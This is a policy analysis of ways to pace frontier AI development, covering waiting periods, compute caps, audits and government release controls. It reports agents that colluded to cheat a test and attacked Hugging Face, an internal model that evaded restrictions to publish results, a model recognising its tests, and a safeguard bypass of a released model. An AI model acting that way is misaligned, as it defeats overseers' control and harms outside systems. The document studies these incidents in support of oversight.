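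OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they communicated with each other to cheat on a test, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents had done, working at OpenAI for a total of six days. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

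A test this large differs in kind from one with a few agents. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out by itself. The chance that at least one escapes is about 1% with 10 agents, but about 70% with 1,200. Only one or two are likely to get out if the agents can't communicate, but if they can, the first to succeed may tell all the others. A larger test also gives one agent's bad idea far more chances to reach another agent that can use it, since 10 agents form 45 possible pairs and 1,200 form about 719,000.

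The developer should treat the number of agents, their ability to communicate and the systems they can reach as separate permissions, and expand one at a time. Small tests may reveal a lot about single agents. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news coverage hostile to Anthropic, reports that AISI recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. At that rate, about 35 runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one such run. To find problems that arise only between agents, the developer still needs to test intermediate sizes, such as 100 agents and then 400.

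Smaller steps might not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI continued despite warnings. Agents in training runs had tried to get around their restrictions in May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the hacking tests, but the on-call staff advised that the tests did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline. It fixed the known weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents found another way out the next day. The incident-response leaders did not know how significant the agents' communication was. They had repaired the security fault without addressing the agents' tendency to look for such faults. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

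Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) recommends putting stronger checks on public release while letting development continue. It compares this to the drug industry, where laboratories may study dangerous compounds but must test a drug before pharmacies can sell it. For AI, this approach would miss risks that arise before release. Unlike a drug compound, an AI system may try to get out of the laboratory, and a check at release would never have applied to a prototype that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

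### How OpenAI paused and restarted

OpenAI had already withdrawn a model from its own staff that year. It had built the model to work alone for very long periods and had let a limited group of employees use it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model behaved in ways that existing tests had missed. In one case, its instructions were to share a result only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions and posted the result on a public website.

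OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method, and several later used it to set records on a public benchmark. Even a small internal deployment can therefore have effects outside the company that a rollback can't undo.

Earlier models gave up when they met the same restrictions. For a model that keeps trying, session length acts as another permission, because a longer session gives it more chances to get around a restriction. If an agent makes one attempt a minute and each has a 1% chance of working, it has about a 10% chance of succeeding in ten minutes and a 45% chance in an hour. A developer could start with ten-minute sessions and lengthen them after each review, as Microsoft did with the number of turns in Bing Chat.

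OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low-severity. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The replay used a small set of known failures, so it is stronger evidence that OpenAI had dealt with those failures than that OpenAI would catch new ones. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it linked its test agents to the Hugging Face attack. It had not applied its monitoring to every training run and test that used tools.

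After the attack, OpenAI restarted its research in stages:

1. It immediately paused frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access.
2. It restored a more limited way to run code, then decided separately whether each type of work could resume.
3. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened and tested the training environments.
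4. It continued with smaller-scale training and tests under stricter controls, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.
5. On 28 August, it restarted the large run.

Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI therefore didn't simply restart the runs from smallest to largest. It seems to have judged each run by its risks and the security of its environment.

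This is the clearest public example of a developer sizing its steps inside training, but OpenAI did not publish the size of the runs or what result would have kept the larger one on hold. These details matter because a small run without harmful events may not justify a much larger one. Suppose Heron's successor makes a million attempts in a small run without a harmful event. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be one in 333,000. At that rate, a run of 50 million attempts would produce about 150 harmful events.

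OpenAI also tried to respond faster, with a new system meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. In an hour, the training run for Heron's successor would make about 67,000 attempts and cause fewer than one harmful event on average, compared with about 176 in the 11 days between 8 and 19 July. The hour starts only when the monitor detects something, though, so the limit doesn't protect against behaviour that the monitor misses.

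Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate their output. If generating attempts takes 70% of a training run's compute, monitoring adds about 14% to the run's total, so a 30-day run takes 34 days on the same chips. After four such runs, monitoring would have added more time than the two-week pause. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the attack had probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million in compute. An OpenAI spokesperson said in September that Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks", according to Fortune (2026).

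In tests modelled on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe. If Astra recognised half of 100 such tests, only the other 50 would be good evidence, and they could rule out only attack rates above about 6%. If it recognised all 100, the absence of attacks would be almost no evidence that it was safe.

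OpenAI has since called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends it to cover training and fine-tuning as well as release.

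A safety case could limit the size of a run by stating the conditions under which its argument holds. For example, Heron's developer might argue that a test with 100 agents is safe because the agents can't reach each other or the internet, each session ends after two hours, and a monitor has caught 95% of planted violations. If a researcher wanted 1,200 agents or a shared memory, the developer would need a new argument. Reviewers would also have to decide what evidence would make them reject the case, since a developer under commercial pressure can always write a persuasive document.

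### Letting a model work on its successor

Letting a developer's researchers use a new model to build the next one greatly expands the model's permissions. An unnoticed flaw could affect the successor's code or training data, and the developer may then use that successor to build another model. The faster this happens, the less time people have to examine each model.

Some evidence suggests that internal use of AI is already speeding up progress. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is critical of Anthropic, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that about 80% of the speedup probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. METR considered the evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and Anthropic redacted most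 of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period covers only research aimed at making future models more capable, so staff can use a new frontier model for alignment, security and other safety work immediately. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. In a passage Häggström quotes, Amodei says companies have long used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, and the danger is at the other extreme, where models build their successors without human understanding. He wants the wait to keep companies away from that extreme.

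Anthropic's pretraining delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, came before the next model existed, whereas a wait after training begins when people can already study the new model. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the work was not satisfactory by January. Delaying before training makes sense for risks such as theft of the weights, because security has to be in place as soon as the weights exist.

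How much staff can learn during a wait before release depends on how they use it. Suppose they give the new model 2,000 monitored safety tasks a day and notice every failure. In 14 days, they could expect to find a failure that occurs once in about 9,000 tasks, and in 90 days, one that occurs once in 60,000. Long tasks are harder to test. If a task takes the model a week, only two fit one after another in 14 days, compared with 12 in 90 days. Staff could run many in parallel, but a 14-day wait would leave them little time to fix problems from the first batch and test again.

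### How much a waiting period slows progress

Suppose each generation takes G days of work and can't begin until the developer may use the previous model. A wait of W days then lengthens the cycle from G to G + W, and the pace falls to

G / (G + W).

If a generation takes 60 days, a 14-day wait reduces the pace to 81% (60/74) of what it would be without the wait, and a 90-day wait reduces it to 40% (60/150).

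This formula assumes that all capabilities research stops during the wait, but researchers can carry on with older models. If they work at a fraction f of the speed that the new model would allow, they complete fW days' worth of work during the wait. As long as this is not enough to finish the generation, the pace is

G / (G + (1 − f)W).

METR's estimate gives a rough value for f. If the pace at Anthropic doubled from one unit to two, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then losing all of that extra help would leave 1.2 units, or 60% of the current pace. The ends of METR's range give about 82% and 47%. A wait removes only the newest model, so the real value of f may be higher. The last column of the table uses 60%.

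| Wait | Length of cycle if work stops | Pace if work stops | Generations a year if work stops | Pace if older models work at 60% speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 100% | 6.1 | 100% |
| 14 days | 74 days | 81% | 4.9 | 91% |
| 60 days | 120 days | 50% | 3.0 | 71% |
| 90 days | 150 days | 40% | 2.4 | 63% |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's current rule slows capabilities research by about 9%, which is small enough that an error in the estimated length of a generation could easily hide it.

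A fixed wait has more effect as AI development speeds up. If a generation took 10 days instead of 60, and work stopped during the wait, the 14-day rule would cut the pace to 42% of what it would be without a wait, and a 90-day rule would cut it to 10%. A developer could complete at most 26 generations a year under the first rule and four under the second, however fast the models became. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, presumably for this reason.

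But the limit disappears if older models can do the job. If a generation normally takes 10 days and older models work at 60% speed, the next generation would take about 17 days. A developer could complete five generations during a 90-day wait without breaking the rule, although the work would slow somewhat as the permitted model fell further behind. A law meant to prevent runaway self-improvement would therefore need to limit how many generations a developer can complete in a given period, as well as how soon it can use each one.

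A required wait between generations also doesn't limit how much each one improves on the last. A developer allowed fewer generations might use more compute on each, so the rule would work better alongside capability checkpoints.

### Too short, unverifiable or too powerful

The calculation strengthens Häggström's complaint that 14 days is too short. His total of 84 days over six generations assumed no progress during the waits. If older models work at 60% speed, the delay is about 34 days. With the same adjustment, the proposed legal wait would cause a delay of roughly 5–7 months over six generations, instead of 12–18.

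Amodei presents the 14-day rule as an experiment and a "first small step". He says Anthropic might lengthen the delay over time, and that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next. This is a fair defence, because staff have to learn how to keep a model out of some research while allowing it in other research, and the rule gives them practice. It would be more convincing if Anthropic had announced what it would measure and what result would lead to a longer delay.

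Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check whether Anthropic follows the rule, because the company decides what counts as capabilities research and has not promised to publish a log of the jobs that use a new model. It adds that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pretraining. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real, but only the company's own statements support the exact dates. An embedded evaluator could inspect the logs without publishing trade secrets. But thezvi reports that companies have not given such evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, and asks who would judge whether a developer's risk assessment is good enough.

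Voluntary pauses also depend on each company's view of its own risks. In August, OpenAI paused training while Anthropic maintained that it didn't need to pause if it followed its safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Three months later, Anthropic was delaying its own training. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but competitors can't plan around them.

A law would address this by making everyone wait, but some critics think it would give the regulator too much power. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He argues that Amodei has no plan for keeping the officials in line, and that large companies would write rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow. The concern about discretion is serious because the proposal sets no upper limit on the wait. If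 an agency extended it from 90 days to 180, the pace in the simple model would fall from 40% to 25%. Congress could set a limit and require the agency to give reasons that a company can challenge in court.

The rule could also penalize whichever company is ahead. Suppose the law imposes a 90-day wait only on models that advance the frontier, and one developer finishes such a model 60 days before its closest rival finishes an equally good one. The rival's model doesn't advance the frontier, so the rival could use it for research on day 60, while the leader would have to wait until day 90. Companies might then prefer to finish second. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the same wait to every model above a fixed level of capability.

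## Compute budgets and caps set across a company or an industry

Several groups would limit the total compute that a company, or the whole industry, spends on making models more capable, rather than review or delay each model separately. This would affect most of the compute that some developers now use. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers.

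### Disclosure first, then a 15% cap

The most detailed plan comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 18 November 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute, and then move much of it from capabilities research to serving customers and safety research. The paper's main estimate assumes that capabilities research is capped at 15% of compute.

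The disclosures would work as follows:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it and how many GPU-hours it took. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip.
2. AI systems and staff sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work. They convert different chips to a common unit and estimate how much compute was idle.
3. The company publishes the shares, and an independent auditor checks them.

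Larsen and Dean define capabilities research broadly. It includes training more capable models, experiments on algorithms and data, and any internal use of AI that helps with these. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts too. They illustrate the change with an imaginary company, whose published figures don't quite add up to 100%:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
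| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

### Where the year of delay comes from

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Their group had already used its simulation of AI progress to model a stricter policy in August, in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The paper assumes that the policy would begin once AI could fully automate software engineering. Companies would then spend 5% of their compute on capabilities, and by-products of safety research would contribute as much to capabilities as another 5%.

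A cruder calculation gives a shorter delay. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that having 16 times as much compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months. Cutting the capabilities share from 64% to 15% removes about 2.1 doublings, or roughly seven months of progress. This calculation treats the cut as a one-time loss of progress. If AI is speeding up its own development, the delay could be longer, because a cap would also slow that speedup.

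The delay depends on the share of compute a company starts at and how it uses the other 85%. By the same calculation, a company that starts at 40% would lose less than five months. If it starts at 64% but its other work contributes as much to capabilities as another 10% of its compute would, the delay falls from seven months to just over four. A January start left only about six weeks after publication to set up the logs and find auditors. Larsen and Dean say that they published quickly because the situation was urgent, and that they are not very confident in any particular detail.

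They also think a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up a more durable arrangement, such as their group's Plan A or Plan S, an international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under Plan A, the United States and China would cooperate to pause frontier development for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares Plan A's picture of world leadership to a fairy tale. If neither plan is ready when the year ends, the cap will have delayed the danger without reducing it much, except through any safety research the companies did in the meantime.

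### The options in the August post

Lifland and colleagues set out four options for American regulation, from the easiest to the hardest to carry out. They would adopt them roughly in that order, but would choose only one of the second and third.

- **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their most capable models, including internal ones. The government could enforce this by requiring them to spend all their compute on serving customers.
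- **Minimum shares.** Companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, and the government adjusts these shares as it measures capabilities.
- **Older models for research.** Companies may use AI in AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government sets a maximum.

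The second option would require companies to publish the code and results, with few exceptions, so auditors wouldn't have to decide whether each project was really about safety. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its rivals. Lifland and colleagues would start the safety minimum at about 5%, in case companies found a way to misuse it, and raise it later.

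The nine-month rule is about three times as long as the longest waiting period Amodei recommends. Lifland and colleagues expect the rule to have more effect when AI is improving quickly. It would also delay when a new model could sabotage research on its successor.

Their example of the fourth option is a 1% limit on each company's existential risk per month. With three companies and independent risks, that adds up to about 42% over 18 months, close to their illustrative target of 40%. Without pacing, the risk in their example is 75%. But if the limit slowed development so that the same progress took 30 months, the total would reach about 60%. Regulators would therefore have to lower the monthly limit as development slowed.

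### Hard limits and budgets that grow

A hard cap is an amount of compute that nobody may exceed. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) called for hard caps on the compute used both to train AI and to run it, enforced by law and by security features built into AI chips. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, measured in FLOP, and restrict dangerous research. The coalition would track AI chips and check how they are used, and the limits would last until development could continue without catastrophic risk.

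Under a 15% cap, by contrast, a company that doubles its total compute may also double the compute it uses for capabilities. A fixed limit on training runs doesn't have this problem, and inspectors don't need to classify every small job. But the limit weakens as algorithms improve. If they improve by 2.8x a year, as Anthropic once estimated, a run at the limit in two years would be equivalent to one almost eight times as large today. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, a 2025 analysis by the research organisation Forethought, also warns that using more compute to run models could undermine rules based on training compute. Aguirre's cap on running AI partly addresses this.

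A third possibility is a budget that grows only after a successful review. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls such a limit conditional because it depends on something such as a risk assessment, unlike a constant cap, which is unconditional.

The following schedule is an invented illustration, not a proposal from any developer or government. Heron's developer gets a budget of 4 million GPU-hours for eight weeks of capabilities research. Its best model is 20 points below the score on a hacking test that reviewers believe dangerous. At each review, they apply these rules, using the strictest one that fits:

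| Evidence | Next eight-week budget |
|---|---|
| The score rose no faster than forecast, a monitor caught all 60 planted violations, and the logs account for all the chips | Enlarge by half |
| A test is unfinished, or the monitor missed a violation | Hold |
| The score rose much faster than forecast | Cut to the amount expected to use half the remaining points |
| A model reached an outside system without permission, or auditors found hidden compute | Nothing until the cause is fixed, then half the previous budget |

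By the rule of three, a monitor that catches all 60 planted violations probably catches at least 95% of similar ones. The reviewers forecast that the hacking score will rise by half a point per million GPU-hours. The first four reviews might then go like this:

| Period | Budget (GPU-hours) | Rise in score | Points left | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 million | 2 | 18 | Enlarge |
| 2 | 6 million | 3 | 15 | Hold, because the monitor missed 9 violations |
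| 3 | 6 million | 3 | 12 | Enlarge |
| 4 | 9 million | 8 | 4 | Cut |
| 5 | 2.25 million | – | – | – |

In the fourth period, the reviewers expected a rise of 4.5 points, but the actual rise was 8, or about 0.89 points per million GPU-hours. They are willing to use two of the four points left, which allows 2.25 million GPU-hours at that rate. Over the five periods, the developer gets 27.25 million GPU-hours, about half what it would have had if every review had enlarged the budget.

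This schedule slows the developer most when its models are close to the dangerous level. Lifland and colleagues criticise constant caps because such caps gain most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak. Time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research.

A conditional budget also relies much more on judgement. Reviewers might choose the wrong test, and a company with expensive chips sitting idle will press them for a larger budget. Lifland and colleagues expect similar pressure on risk assessors, and add that a government could use the assessors' judgements to punish a company it dislikes, which is harder with one cap for everyone. A regulator could combine the two by letting each company's budget grow after reviews, but never above a common cap. In this example the cap would soon matter, since a budget that grew by half every eight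 weeks would be almost 14 times as large after a year.

### Better algorithms

Lifland would have regulators limit compute for research as well as for training runs, because researchers need experiments to find better algorithms, and those algorithms make a compute limit less effective. If a rule only delayed training, unused improvements would build up during the delay, and other companies or countries might steal them.

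A cap on research wouldn't stop improvements that need very little compute. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) treats activities that need little compute as negligible. This is reasonable if most progress comes from large experiments, but a clever idea tested on a few chips could still be worth more than months of compute-heavy work.

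### Research that looks like customer service

A company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to generate training data for its next model, so the cap needs a definition of capabilities research that companies can't easily get around. Westover and Sheffield say the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one that leaves companies free to do safety research and serve the public. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI.

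Conversations with customers can also become training data. Larsen and Dean propose that companies separately disclose how much of their service to customers feeds back into training. Lifland describes a less obvious loophole: a company's public model does AI research outside the company, and staff then bring in the results. A company could also use a competitor's public model for its own research. If the imaginary company spent 51% of its compute on customers and a tenth of that secretly went to its own research, the share it really spent on capabilities would be about five percentage points higher than it reported.

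### Checking the accounts

A company can mislead auditors by mislabelling jobs they can see or by running jobs on chips they don't know about. Mislabelling is easier to detect. If 1% of logged jobs have a false label, an auditor who examines 300 random jobs from the log has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false label, assuming the auditor can recognise it.

Auditors have to count a company's chips to find hidden jobs. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which can supply 216 million GPU-hours in 90 days, but its logs show only 200 million. The missing 16 million are about 7% of the total, the same as the idle share in Larsen and Dean's example. If the company used those hours for capabilities research, a reported share of 15% would actually be about 22%. Auditors would therefore need evidence, perhaps from electricity records, that chips reported as idle were not in use.

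Compute budgets and caps are practical because, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), compute is measurable and only a few companies have enough of it to matter. A company might split a large job into smaller ones to stay under a limit, but *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, concludes that regulators could probably detect this.

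Lifland argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI needs these checks. To verify Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, for example, an auditor would have to confirm that no hidden chips were running the restricted model.

Lifland and colleagues think that government-backed auditors embedded in companies should be enough within the United States. An international agreement would need stronger methods, such as devices that monitor the traffic between chips, because a country can cheat in ways a company can't. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether countries can check each other's compliance. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools aren't ready. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data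 centres down, and that better tools would allow them to reopen.

### Antitrust law

Companies that agreed among themselves on a 15% cap would risk breaking American antitrust law. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as automatically illegal and judge others by weighing their benefits against their harms. Holland & Knight warns that if a court saw a pacing agreement as simply a restriction on output, a safety justification probably wouldn't save it. A promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable would look very different to a court. An existing law that protects joint research would offer only partial protection.

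Companies could reduce this risk by publishing their allocations and choosing their own caps. Larsen and Dean hope this would start a "race to the top", in which each company tries to show that it is more careful than the others. But companies may abandon a voluntary cap when they face competition. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. A legal cap would apply to every company and wouldn't need an agreement between them.

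### Rivals abroad

An American cap would slow American developers, and Chinese developers might use the time to catch up. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are about six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if their developers couldn't learn from American work, for example by training on the answers of American models.

The earlier estimate for compute gives a rough idea of how much a cap would reduce the American lead. If American companies cut their capabilities share from 64% to 15% and Chinese companies changed nothing, the American advantage in research compute would fall from 16x to less than 4x, and the lead it supports would fall from 13 months to about six. If Chinese developers could still close half of that gap by copying, about three months would remain. But if copying were still worth 6.5 months, as IFP estimates it is now, the lead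 would disappear. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would eliminate a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it, partly because slower American progress would leave Chinese developers less to copy.

Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would take about a year to catch up even if American development stopped. The United States could speed up again if China came too close. They also doubt that racing is safe, because American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, and a stolen model would end the American lead at once.

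Neither the US nor the Chinese government has accepted this reasoning. In September, President Trump said a slowdown would let China catch up, and Beijing dismissed calls for one as "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

### Who would support which kind of limit

The widest agreement within the industry is on building tools to pace automated AI development. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build them, but didn't ask for any particular cap.

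IFP prefers a conditional limit. It would first identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and encourage companies to move resources elsewhere only if a threshold were crossed. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides even then, but they still recommend preparing for it through greater transparency and better verification. This suggests that audited disclosures could win support from people who oppose a cap. Lifland and colleagues point out that the nine-month rule might also appeal to sceptics, because anyone who doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to have few downsides.

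The policy writer Anton Leicht is more worried about who would support a pause. In March, Leicht (2026) called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics". According to *contra leicht on ai pauses*, a critic's response, he thinks a pause appeals to the more radical wings of both American parties and not to centrists. In what appears to be his reply to the critic, Leicht distinguishes a unilateral pause from one combined with verifiable export controls. He expects a broad coalition to find the unilateral kind much more attractive, because the controls are hard to set up and people who simply dislike AI don't need them. Safety advocates could therefore help build a movement for limits and then get a version they think is dangerous.

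American voters seem open to limits of some kind. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin reports that four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs to avoid being blocked in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members. With 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic House members, a bill backed by every Democrat would still need 11 more senators and up to 40 more House members.

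## Government rules on first releases and review periods

In June 2026, before a bill reached Congress, the American executive branch used an executive order, an export-control directive and a request to influence who could use new models and when. The European Union instead ties developers' duties to training compute, and California issues permits for driverless cars in stages.

### Thirty days of government access

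The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities.

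Under the order, the 30 days come before the partners get the model, not before public release as some news reports said. The public usually gets it later, so the total delay can be longer than 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out. The order also doesn't restrict internal deployment, so a developer could spend the whole period using the model to build its successor. Amodei's proposed legal wait is meant to prevent this.

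Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had compared an earlier version of the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves drugs. The final order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models, but the government used a compulsory power ten days later.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of vetted organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched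 off both models for everyone.

The directive cited national security without giving details. Anthropic later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and NSA reviewers had also raised the risk that the technology could reach people the government wanted to keep it from.

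Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came back in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). This stage covered around 100 organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Some of Anthropic's foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5.

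The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first. This makes sense if the government was weighing what each model allowed against who could use it, because 100 vetted defenders are less likely to misuse a powerful tool than the public is to misuse a restricted one. But officials probably learned little from the first stage about the second. The use of Mythos 5 could not show how well Fable 5's safeguards worked, and users had Mythos 5 for at most five days before Fable 5 returned.

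The decision seems to have depended more on a repair to the safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company trained a new classifier, an automated system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, that stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Lutnick gave a vaguer public explanation, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

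### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

On 26 June, OpenAI announced three GPT-5.6 models, of which Sol was the most capable. At the government's request, it gave them first to about 20 partners. OpenAI said it had told the government about the partners' participation, while the Associated Press reported that the administration had approved the partners. OpenAI had been showing the models to officials for a month and had expected it might have to stagger the release. It had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI made the models generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

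Officials said that early access would let them identify threats such as cyberattacks and military misuse before a model spread widely. They had become more worried after Anthropic warned that Mythos was good at finding flaws that hackers could use. OpenAI said that Sol did not cross its own risk threshold, but acknowledged that combining it with other tools could create unforeseen risks. It gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

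OpenAI objected to how the government had controlled access. It accepted the preview as a short-term step but said the process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the model from developers, businesses and defenders who needed it. Altman said he had no problem with extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral.

Restricting customer access also did nothing about the danger inside OpenAI, where GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face incident. The agents in that test got onto the internet on 8 July, the day before the model's general release.

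### Objections to the withdrawal

More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was hampering defensive work. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the ban. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

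Anthropic's tests support the same conclusion. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight other models it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Stamos reached a similar conclusion, and anyone with the report could repeat the comparison. The government may have had other evidence, but it never described its concern in enough detail for outsiders to assess it.

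Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. But it argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt almost every new release. No developer can currently rule out every bypass, so if any bypass is grounds for withdrawal, no release size would be acceptable.

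One alternative is to match the response to the severity of the bypass. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack;
- how easily people can find it.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same things. A regulator might ask for a fix within two weeks if the score is low, and cut the number of users immediately if it is high. Anthropic developed its draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and did not attach release sizes to the scores.

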